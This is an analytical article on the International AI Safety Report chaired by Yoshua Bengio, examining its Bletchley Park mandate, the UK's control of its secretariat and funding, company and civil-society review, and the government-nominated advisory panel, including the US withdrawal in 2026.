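# The Bletchley Park mandate for Yoshua Bengio's "State of the Science" report on AI

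## What was agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023

The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the UK announced that the countries attending had agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on AI, and that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. This became the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how people can limit that harm. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute to each full edition.

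The announcement was six short paragraphs long. Bengio and several ministers have since described it as an international mandate, which raises the question of whether the report is a UK publication with foreign advisers or a joint undertaking of some thirty governments. The documents from that week support something in between, though closer to a UK publication.

### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

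About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The United States and China both sent government representatives. In September, the UK had published five objectives for the meeting, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier AI".

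On the first day, the countries defined frontier AI in a political declaration, which the UK published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They meant highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models". They also included some specialised systems that could cause harm. Read literally, "today's" fixes the threshold at November 2023, and many models have passed it since. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses a moving threshold instead, covering the most advanced systems at the time of writing and future systems that might be more capable still.

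Much of the Declaration is general. The countries identified deliberate misuse and loss of control as sources of substantial risk, expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They also acknowledged everyday harms such as bias and privacy violations. They agreed to identify the risks they had in common, build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and maintain that understanding as capabilities grew. They would also make domestic policies to match the risks, while recognising that national approaches might differ, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

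The Declaration contains no mention of a report, an expert panel or Bengio. All of that came a day later, in a separate text.

### Sunak's proposal

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed the idea a week earlier, on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to address them together without one. He added that this understanding would have to keep changing, since each wave of models would be more advanced than the last.

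Sunak wanted "a truly global expert panel", with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. His inspiration was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body of 195 member governments founded in 1988, which assesses published research on climate change and does no research of its own.

Sunak had proposed that the nominees publish the report, but under the arrangement the UK announced on 2 November, they advise while Bengio and a group of academics produce it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, which closed the summit, Sunak (2023) recalled his proposal for a panel that would publish a report and said that "the whole international community has agreed", without mentioning the change. The UK's own list had 29 countries and the European Union, which cover a good share of the world's population and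 nearly all of its leading AI companies, but not the whole international community. Those governments had backed something that looks more like a commissioned review with a board of national advisers than a second IPCC.

### The terms of the founding statement

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), called the founding statement from here on, set the Report's terms. Its subtitle calls it a "Statement by the Chair", meaning the UK as summit host, not Bengio.

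The governments at the summit agreed to support a report on what frontier AI can do and what dangers it carries, and the work was to be "international, independent and inclusive". The UK did not define "independent" or say whom the work should be independent of. In his foreword to the first interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it. So the meaning of "independent" came from an understanding between the Chair and the government that had hired him.

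The Report's core task was to summarise the best existing research without producing new material. It therefore involves no experiments on AI models and no new data collection. Its contribution is to select and compare studies and judge how strong the evidence is. This is an obvious weakness in a young field, since a review can offer little information about a danger that nobody has studied. The founding statement partly addresses this by including another task, identifying priorities for further research. A list of gaps can help a government decide what to fund, even when the dangers are not yet understood.

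The UK also gave the Report a "narrowly defined scope". It would review the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. The terms do not require an account of AI's benefits or of its effects on society as a whole.

The Report also could not make policy or regulatory recommendations, which was probably the restriction governments cared about most. It would only "help to inform" domestic and international policy. None of the summit documents gives a reason, but the likely one is that governments were taking different approaches to regulation. The EU was negotiating a binding AI law, the US was relying heavily on voluntary commitments by companies, China had rules of its own, and Sunak had just told the Royal Society that the UK would not "rush to regulate". The Report would have lost some of its sponsors if it had recommended any one of these approaches. It can therefore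 describe a safeguard and assess the evidence for it, but cannot advise a government to require it.

The Report was due "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit", which could have meant either of two summits. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), a press release of the same day, South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France would host the next in-person one after a year. The UK eventually aimed for both, with an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025.

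Under another clause, the Report was to inform and complement the work of the UN; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that had issued AI principles in 2019; and the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller intergovernmental group. Its analysis would also feed into the work of the UN's AI Advisory Body, a group of experts then starting to study how the world might govern AI. The UK was joining many bodies already working on AI, and the Report's narrow scope was partly an assurance that it would not duplicate their work. Bengio has since used the clause in the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, in part to complement a newer UN scientific panel with a wider remit.

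The UK undertook to set up the secretariat, whose staff would support the Chair and the advisory panel. This is the only practical resource in the founding statement, which sets no budget, no length of term for the Chair and no procedure for settling disagreements. It also includes no promise of a second report, although the UK wrote of sustaining a shared understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which is hard to do with a single publication.

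### Bengio's appointment

The UK, not the countries at the summit, appointed Bengio. According to the founding statement, the UK commissioned him "as host of the AI Safety Summit", and the Chair's Summary specifies that the commission came from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement by Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montréal, Bengio said he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government". Only the UK government's press release says the countries agreed that Bengio would lead the work, which makes their support for a report look like approval of its chair.

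The founding statement gives two of Bengio's credentials. He had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, which he shared in 2018 with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. He also sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General on science and technology broadly. That board is easy to confuse with the UN's AI Advisory Body, which the Report was supposed to inform, and with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established only in August 2025. Bengio now co-chairs that panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

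The press release also described Bengio as the most-cited computer scientist in the world and an existing adviser to the UK government. It quoted him as saying that far less was invested in protecting the public from AI than in making AI more capable. He therefore came to the job with a public position on a policy question, although the terms of the job barred the Report from taking one.

UK documents from 2 November describe differently what Bengio was to chair. It was "the Report" in the founding statement, "the Report's writing group" in the Chair's Summary, and "the production of the inaugural report" in Sunak's remarks. A week later, ministers told both Houses, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that he would "Chair the delivery of the report".

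Somebody who chairs a writing group runs the drafting and may then hand the text to a higher authority for approval, whereas somebody who chairs the Report answers for all of it. The IPCC works somewhat like the first arrangement, with scientists writing the text and governments approving the summary for policymakers line by line. For three months, Bengio's role could be read either way. The UK settled the question on 1 February 2024 in its rules for the project, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which give the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the Report and the power to appoint the people who write it.

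### The Report's names

The publication has changed its name often enough to mislead anyone searching for it.

| Date | Name |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | "State of AI Science" report, in Sunak's proposal |
| 2 November 2023 | "State of the Science" Report |
| 1 February 2024 | International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety |
| 17 May 2024 | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
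| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report |

The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced the February 2024 name change as a re-branding. Its headline already used the short form, "International AI Safety Report", which became official a year later. The January 2025 edition kept the May 2024 name as its subtitle. "Frontier AI" dropped out of the title early, and the published editions define their subject as general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The original name survives in the secretariat's email address, which still contained "AIStateofScience" as late as February 2026.

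### How far "mandate" is the right word

In diplomacy, a mandate usually means that a group of states has instructed and authorized someone to act. The UN's scientific panel on AI has one because the General Assembly created it. The Report's position is weaker, since the countries at Bletchley Park "agreed to support" a report and the UK commissioned it. The founding statement is the UK's account of what the others had agreed. It has no signatures and, unlike a typical treaty, no provisions on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal. No government took on a legal duty to pay for the Report, nominate an adviser or act on the findings.

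The Chair's Summary also presents the Report as the UK's project. In it, the UK government wrote that all the countries attending "welcomed the UK's initiative". It also wrote, more strongly, that digital ministers were "pleased to commit to working together" on the Report. This is a real political commitment, but it is vague and the wording is the UK's.

Later descriptions tend to make the agreement sound stronger. In his foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio stays close to the original, writing that the countries present "agreed to support the creation of this report" and thanking the UK for starting the process. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, wrote of "the mandate of the 30 nations" but explained that those nations had agreed to support the Report and that the UK had commissioned it. With that explanation, "mandate"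 is not very misleading, though one of the 30 was the EU, which is not a nation.

Bengio's blog post on the interim version, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes the mandate less precisely. It refers to an "international mandate" following from "a resolution taken by 30 countries", together with representatives of the EU and the UN. The backing was international and did come before the work, but "resolution" suggests a formal text that states adopted together, and the Report has no such text behind it. The Declaration does use the verb "resolve", but about cooperation and a research network. The founding statement does not list the UN among those represented. A UK government press release of May 2024 made a related mistake by presenting the Report as part of the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration set the aim of a shared scientific understanding,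 and the UK proposed the Report as a means to it.

The UK government initiated the report, and the other governments at the summit endorsed the idea. In November 2023 they endorsed a single report, due before the next summit. The 2026 edition, Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has the strongest wording about its origins. Bengio traced it in his foreword to a "mandate by world leaders", and he and his colleagues wrote in the executive summary that the governments attending the summit "initiated this Report". In the abstract, they wrote that the whole series "was mandated by the nations attending". These passages are right about the political backing, and leaders did take part in the summit's second day, but they overstate what the governments agreed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues gave a better description in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*,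 where they wrote that the UK government "led" the other countries and the EU in launching the report.

"Mandate" is defensible, then, as shorthand for many governments' public support, on stated terms, for work that one of them commissioned. They supported doing the work but did not endorse its results. Every edition so far has carried a disclaimer that the Report does not represent the views of the governments that supported its development.

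## How the report is written and who has the final say

The UK government's "principles and procedures", published in February 2024, give Bengio, as Chair, final authority over the Report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. A panel of government nominees advises him, but he can overrule it. It is less clear how independent he is, because the UK set up the arrangement he works within, pays for it and provides most of its staff.

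### Writers, advisers and secretariat

The Chair begins work on an edition by appointing a writing group and senior advisers. The writing group drafts the text, and the advisers, who are established researchers, guide the writers and review their drafts. The rules call for people with a range of backgrounds and views. Everyone appointed shares credit for the Report, which must name them all.

Bengio has appointed people who disagree with each other. The senior advisers for both the 2025 and 2026 editions included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. But no outside body checks the balance of views, so it depends on Bengio's judgement.

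The team also has more tiers than before. For the interim version of May 2024, one lead writer and a scientific lead worked with 15 other writers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list two lead writers, three chapter leads, four "core writers" and 24 other members of the writing group.

The secretariat handles the administration. Its staff recruit the writers, advise the Chair on whom to choose, convene the government panel, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also advise him on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Coordinating edits and advising on presentation are formally administrative tasks, but they require civil servants to work closely with the text. Of the 14 secretariat staff listed in 2026, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models and publishes research on them, and five worked at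 Mila.

### What counts as evidence

AI research often appears online long before a journal reviews it, and the rules allow the writers to cite such work. But they may use only "high-quality" sources and must acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They must also state where experts agree and explain where and why experts disagree.

The rules don't define "high-quality", but Bengio did in the interim version, using six criteria. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses possible objections in good faith, describes its methods, is clear about their limitations, and has been influential in the scientific community. The last criterion suits the field poorly, since a preprint from a few months ago has had little time to become influential, and influential papers can be wrong. Bengio did not specify how many of the six a source must meet, so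 the list is more guidance than a test.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose products the Report assesses. The interim version puts an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published the work or if at least half of a preprint's authors worked for one. This warning is useful but incomplete. The 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, written almost entirely by OpenAI researchers, has no asterisk, apparently because it appeared at an academic conference. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks.

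The restriction to published work leaves a larger gap. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the process had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data or for considering the public's views, and that much of the latest data on advanced systems is proprietary. The writers can therefore assess what a company has published about a model but not the test results it has kept private.

### How companies became reviewers

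In a note at the end of the interim version, Bengio wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". Japan's nominee on the advisory panel, however, worked for Sony Group. Four British research and policy organisations also commented on the draft, as did the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, which hosted the secretariat.

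In the same note, Bengio said he wanted to change this because companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and done some of the risk research that the Report cited, and because civil society groups had also contributed much to the understanding of those risks. He called on both to submit evidence for the full edition. The UK government announced the same change in its press release on the interim version.

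The effect on the next two editions was large:

| Edition | Writers | Senior advisers | Companies reviewing | Civil society organisations reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| January 2025 | 29 | 32 | 14 | 19 |
| February 2026 | 33 | 24 | 18 | 30 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the January 2025 edition. The 2026 list added OpenAI and no longer included Zhipu. That year, NASSCOM was listed under civil society even though it is the trade association of India's technology industry. At least five organisations on the civil society list, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each employed one of the report's writers. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it makes the review less external than the count of 30 suggests.

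Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 review as having two stages. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team combined these drafts and sent the full text to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and the company and civil society reviewers. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair then considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate"; reviewers have no vote or veto.

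This seems a reasonable way to use companies' knowledge without giving them control. A developer can correct a factual error about its own model, and the writers can ignore a complaint about tone. The weakness is that an outsider cannot tell whether a company's comments fixed a mistake or softened a criticism, because the editions name the reviewing organisations but do not publish their comments or the writers' responses.

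### Who controls the text, and who controls the institution

Every published edition includes some version of the claim that the independent experts writing the Report had "full discretion" over its content. Bengio repeated in his 2025 foreword that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first full edition on a web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which made the stronger claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

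That claim is too strong. On the same page, DSIT praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders and said the writers had included feedback where needed. Government nominees also commented. A comment that leads a writer to change a sentence has influenced the report, even if the writer was free to reject it. DSIT could fairly have claimed that neither companies nor governments controlled the report.

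"Full discretion" makes more sense as a claim that no minister or company could dictate the text to Bengio's team than as a literal description of the contributors' powers. The rules support that reading, and Pouget and colleagues, who criticised the process in some detail, did not allege that the UK had altered any findings. Under the same rules, however, the Chair can overrule the writers on wording. In the abstract of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues appear to extend the discretion to all of the more than 100 contributors, including government nominees with only an advisory role.

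They complained about who designed the process, writing that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. One of the paper's two dozen authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was also a member of the writing group, so the criticism came partly from within. Five months later, DSIT instead described the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be right if the UK drafted the rules and the Chair and panel then accepted them. But DSIT did not explain how the panel had agreed or whether it could have changed the rules.

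It is also unclear whether the Chair's editorial control is a defect. Pouget and colleagues listed it among the limits on inclusiveness, and it does give the participating governments less power than they would have over a jointly approved text. But it leaves the UK government with less power too. In the same paper, Pouget and colleagues recommended that independent academics keep editorial control of any successor, though as an international group with a permanent host.

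The UK has much more control over the institution. Its staff dominate the secretariat, and it owns the copyright and publishes the Report in a government research series (the 2026 edition is DSIT 2026/001). Ownership gives it only limited control over the text, because the licence lets anyone copy and adapt it with acknowledgement. Hosting the secretariat gives the UK more influence. This makes the Report dependent on the UK, but it has also brought benefits. Pouget and colleagues considered the AI Safety Institute's expertise "a significant boon" that the UN would struggle to match.

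Each edition of the Report opens with forewords by government ministers, which are separate from the scientists' assessment. Unlike the Report's writers, the ministers are not bound by the rule against policy recommendations. In his 2026 foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data "essential".

### Who pays

Few contract figures are public. In August 2024, the UK government gave Mila a £200,000 contract covering the interim version, which had come out three months earlier, and the full edition that followed. *International Resource* (2025), a DSIT procurement notice published in April 2025, set out a plan to pay Mila £720,000 to deliver the 2026 edition. DSIT confirmed the award in May in a second notice, also called *International Resource* (2025), with a contract running from June 2025 to the end of March 2026.

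Together, the two contracts come to £920,000, excluding VAT. The full cost of the Report is higher, because the notices do not cover the UK's own secretariat staff. They also do not show whether the UK pays Bengio. The second contract pays for specialist writers and others, such as graphic designers and proofreaders.

DSIT awarded both contracts without competition. In 2025 it argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that hiring them through his institute, Mila, would create "a direct link" that no other organisation could provide. Writers hired this way have contracts with Mila rather than a ministry, and DSIT's explanation is one of the better pieces of evidence for editorial independence.

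The same notice also shows the limits of the Report's independence. Bengio is a "direct Ministerial Appointment", which a minister can make without an open competition, and the technology secretary had agreed to extend his term by 12 months. Under the rules, a minister who disliked an edition could not rewrite it, but could decline to renew the Chair's term or fund another edition. Nothing in the record suggests that a minister has threatened to do either. Still, the Report would be better off if its future did not depend on one government's goodwill or on how that government organises its departments. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that the UK merged DSIT's responsibilities into a new business department in July 2026.

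### Interests and affiliations

The 2024 rules also require reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The three editions do this only in part, since they list contributors' employers but have no section for declarations of interest.

A few entries add useful detail. The interim version notes that Paul Christiano advised before joining the US AI Safety Institute and that Pascale Fung did so before taking a role at Meta. But an employer's name does not reveal shares, grants or consulting fees, and two of the 2026 writers are listed only as "Independent". The 2026 edition also thanks about 70 informal reviewers without giving their affiliations, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Contributors may have declared their interests privately to the secretariat, but that would not satisfy a rule about what the Report itself should disclose.

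Other scientific bodies go further. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The paper criticised the UN panel that Bengio now co-chairs, which had also published no declarations from its members.

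Bengio's own position shows why listing affiliations may not be enough. PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes him as scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI systems, and scientific adviser to Mila. LawZero works on technical safeguards, which the Report assesses, and Mila receives the money for the Report's writers. The 2026 edition lists both organisations after his name but does not explain their connection to the Report, which a short declaration could do.

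### Bengio's warnings and his role as Chair

The rule on policy neutrality applies to the Report but not to Bengio, who campaigns publicly for stronger action on AI risk. He separates his roles as Chair and researcher mainly by saying which one he is speaking in. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the 2026 edition, he spoke as a researcher when he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' "rational interest". He did the same when he said he did not know whether researchers could make advanced AI reliably follow human intentions in time.

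Other remarks in the interview are harder to assign to one role. Bengio told Transformer that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The first part is close to a finding of the Report and the second is a mild call to action, but the article does not specify the role in which he made the remark. Mixing findings with advocacy is hard to avoid, because DSIT expects the Chair to promote the Report to policymakers, at summits and in the media. Most of the audience will not distinguish between his two roles.

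After the writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a signed "Chair's note" instead of revising the chapters. He wrote in the first person that he had thought one of the results was out of reach, and that the trends could have "profound implications for AI risks". The note appeared before the key findings, but readers could see that it was his own judgement.

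### Rules written for the first report

The UK wrote the organisational rules, including those on the Chair's powers, to cover only the two versions of the first report. It also said the principles and procedures as a whole "should be reviewed and updated" before any further report.

There is no sign of a published revision to the rules for Bengio's Report. The government page with the rules had a public log of changes, and by autumn 2025 it showed only one since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. DSIT had meanwhile moved the Report to a separate website. Bengio and colleagues mention neither the old rules nor any new ones when they describe how they produced the 2026 edition.

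The old arrangement seems to have continued in practice. The 2026 disclaimer repeats the 2024 wording that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the Report. DSIT's procurement notice of April 2025 also gives Bengio, as Chair, the power to set the scope, choose the writers and advisers, and manage the drafting. The claim of independence depends most on final authority over the wording, which the notice does not mention. Bengio probably still has that authority, but the only published rule granting it was written for the edition published in January 2025.

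## What the government-nominated panel does

Governments take part in the Report mainly through its Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio picks the writers and senior advisers, but the published rules give him no say over whom governments nominate.

The panel does most of its work at the beginning and end of an edition. Under the UK government's rules, members meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. In his foreword to the interim version, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope" and then commenting on the full draft. *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists the same two tasks for the panel in the 2026 edition, so the routine seems to have continued.

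After publication, members are also expected to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the panel's July 2025 membership list. Australia's industry department, for example, published a page about the 2026 edition with a short summary and the names of the Australian contributors. The department added that uncertainty about AI's progress showed that developers and policymakers need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices". That is close to a recommendation, which the Report itself is not allowed to make.

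The panel's members review the Report but do not write it, vote on it or approve it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues specify that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Bengio had described a larger role in the UK government's press release of February 2024, where he said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". He chairs the panel's meetings, so he runs the discussion of his own team's draft, and he afterwards decides which criticisms to accept.

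### Counting the members

Published counts of the countries behind the Report differ, but most are correct for a particular document and date.

| Date | Document | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 | EU | 29 |
| 2 November 2023 | Founding statement | 29 | EU | 30 |
| February 2024 | First panel | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| January 2025 | First full edition | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |
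| February 2026 | Second full edition | 29 | EU, UN, OECD | 32 |

The first difference is Mexico, which is on the UK government's list of countries that supported the Report but not on the list attached to the Declaration a day earlier. The second is New Zealand, which is on neither list but had a nominee on the first panel. It joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024, as the UK government later noted on the page. The founding statement allowed for this because its promise of seats covered "other partner countries" as well as those attending.

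The UK described the membership inconsistently. Its rules give seats to nations "present" at the summit, while its press release refers to nations "invited". Landi (2024), in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*, wrote that the 30 countries had attended. Only "invited" fits New Zealand, which did not attend.

The OECD joined between the interim version and the January 2025 edition, which explains why DSIT referred to "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations". The usual phrase for 2026 is "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only of the two groups combined but is easy to misread as more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues give the exact breakdown in their abstract as 29 nations, with the United States missing, and three organisations.

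Most countries are not represented on the panel, whichever total one uses. Pouget and colleagues criticised the process because only a few dozen countries took part and most of them were rich. Roughly two-thirds of the 30 countries on the January 2025 panel are high-income, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are African. The members are essentially the countries the UK invited to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the published rules do not explain how another country could join. By comparison, the UN scientific panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

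Pouget and colleagues pointed out that many governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI's benefits as about its dangers, so adding countries would create pressure for a wider report and give members more to argue about. This should be less of a problem for Bengio's panel than for a body that works by consensus, because another 30 members would give the secretariat many more comments to sort through but would not have a veto.

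### Who the governments nominate

The July 2025 list has 33 seats, of which 31 had a named member. Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone. (Australia later sent Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency.) Sorting the 31 by their main job gives roughly this picture:

| Kind of post | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Official in a national government, public agency or the EU | 13 | France's national coordinator for AI; a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce |
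| University or research institute | 7 | Professors from Brazil, China and India |
| Government chief scientist or science adviser | 3 | Canada, New Zealand, the UK |
| Official of the UN or OECD | 2 | The UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology |
| Company executive | 2 | The chief technology officer of Sony Group |
| Advisory body or other organisation | 4 | A research fellow at a Dutch government advisory council |

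The categories are not clear-cut. Italy's Andrea Monti was a legal expert for a government undersecretary in 2025, but the interim version had listed him under the University of Chieti-Pescara. The list also wrongly gives South Korea's Kyoung Mu Lee the same job title as the Nigerian nominee, technical adviser to a "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy". Lee is a professor at Seoul National University, as the January 2025 edition had listed him.

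About half the members worked for a national government or the EU. The rules set no qualifications for nominees and refer to members as "representatives". Some are distinguished AI researchers, but others have a seat because AI policy is part of their job.

This matters less for the quality of the science than it might seem, because the writers and senior advisers already supply most of the technical knowledge. A commerce department lawyer is probably not the best person to check a claim about testing models for dangerous abilities, but she may be very good at spotting a sentence that officials will misread. She can also pass the draft to specialists in her department. A ministry is also more likely to use a report that one of its own staff has read closely.

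The January 2025 edition of the Report includes the 33 panel members in its total of 96 "international AI experts". The 2026 executive summary also counts the nominees among its "over 100 independent experts". An official who reviews a draft for a ministry may well be knowledgeable, but is not independent of government in any ordinary sense.

Under the rules, the membership should be reevaluated after each AI Safety Summit, but in practice it has been fairly stable. In July 2025, after summits in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, 27 of the 32 members of the interim version's panel still held their seats. The US seat was one of the five that had changed. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department held it for the first two publications, and Abby Warren, the department's lawyer, had replaced him by July 2025.

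### When members disagree

Under the rules, when panel members disagree, the Chair and secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails after the panel has met, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member cannot stop a sentence from appearing in the report, but can tell readers that they objected to it. This gives members modest influence, because a published objection from a large country's nominee would be awkward for a report that aims at a shared understanding.

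Only one member, Ciarán Seoighe, used the option in the interim version. He was Ireland's nominee and worked for Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. Both entries in the appendix, "Differing views", are his.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that Bengio's team had written that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought the language could still suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for later versions to assess how generative AI was affecting the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He also wanted them to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes, and to discuss human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system. He called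 the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

Seoighe was objecting to emphasis and scope, which an advisory panel full of policy officials is well placed to judge. Neither entry disputes a scientific finding, and his request about regulation was compatible with the ban on policy recommendations.

It is hard to tell how much difference the dissent made. The January 2025 edition states near the front that AI helps people and organisations be more effective most of the time, which might have pleased Seoighe, but Bengio did not link this sentence to the Irish complaint. Seoighe got little of what he asked for on scope. Neither full edition has a section on education or human rights. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues moved further from his request by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects, though they added sections on human autonomy and societal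 resilience.

Neither full edition has a "Differing views" section. This could mean that the members had no remaining objections, or that those who did thought a formal dissent wasn't worth the trouble. The missing section doesn't prove that nobody dissented, because the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. In July 2025, the UK government still stated on its page about Bengio's panel that the Report could note dissenting views.

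No dissent is recorded, but in the January 2025 edition the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". On such questions, the chapters describe the competing views among researchers without linking any view to a member's name or country.

### The US decision of February 2026

On the day the 2026 edition came out, TIME's newsletter *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma* reported that the Trump administration had declined to "sign off" on it. Bengio confirmed this and said that the US had commented on earlier versions.

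Nobody has made the reasons public, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The administration may have disliked something in the text. It may also have wanted to avoid another international undertaking, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Warren's name appeared on the list in July 2025, nearly six months after President Trump returned to office, so the administration was willing to have a nominee on the panel then, and its reason for changing course probably arose later.

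The meaning of "sign" is unclear here, because the published rules include no signing step. The visible result is that the United States is missing from the list of countries with nominees, so declining to sign probably meant declining to be listed.

The practical effect on the text was small. US officials had already commented, many of the writers and senior advisers worked at American universities, and several American AI companies reviewed the draft. The political loss is larger, because the shared understanding of AI risk leaves out the government whose decisions matter most. The US is home to most of the leading AI developers, and its government has more direct power over them than any other panel member.

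The episode also showed that the dissent rule, which lets a government object to a passage in a footnote, does not help a government that doesn't want to be associated with the project at all.

### What "backed by" means

TIME described the 2026 edition as an "intergovernmental report" that 30 governments and international organisations had "cosigned", which suggests a joint statement. The wording in the Report's press release on PR Newswire is more cautious. It describes the edition as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from those countries and organisations, which leaves open what the governments themselves think.

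A government on the 2026 list has nominated someone to the panel, given that person the chance to comment, and allowed its own name to appear. It may also have helped to publicise the report. None of this commits it to the findings. China's presence on the list, for instance, is evidence that its government was content to be associated with the report, but not that it accepts what Bengio's team wrote about losing control of AI.

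The US decision shows that a government can withhold its name, so the presence of the other 29 is a little more informative than it looked before. But their presence is much weaker backing than governments give to an IPCC assessment.

### The case for government approval, and against it

An IPCC assessment, with its line-by-line approval by governments, typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. But this approval makes it easier for governments to build the findings into national policy and international agreements. A minister would find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegation approved. Pouget and colleagues also saw value in the negotiation itself, because the officials who take part go on to meet in other international forums.

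Line-by-line approval delays a report and may dilute its findings. Pouget and colleagues noted that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They thought the danger was greatest where the evidence was most uncertain, such as in estimating how likely a future scenario is. Much of the Report deals with questions of that kind. Line-by-line approval also requires staff and expertise from every participating government, which are harder for poor countries to provide than for rich ones.

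The strongest argument for Bletchley's design is speed, because a summary that governments had spent five years negotiating would describe systems no longer in use. Bengio's team published the interim version about six months after the UK commissioned it, and the first full edition some eight months after that. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

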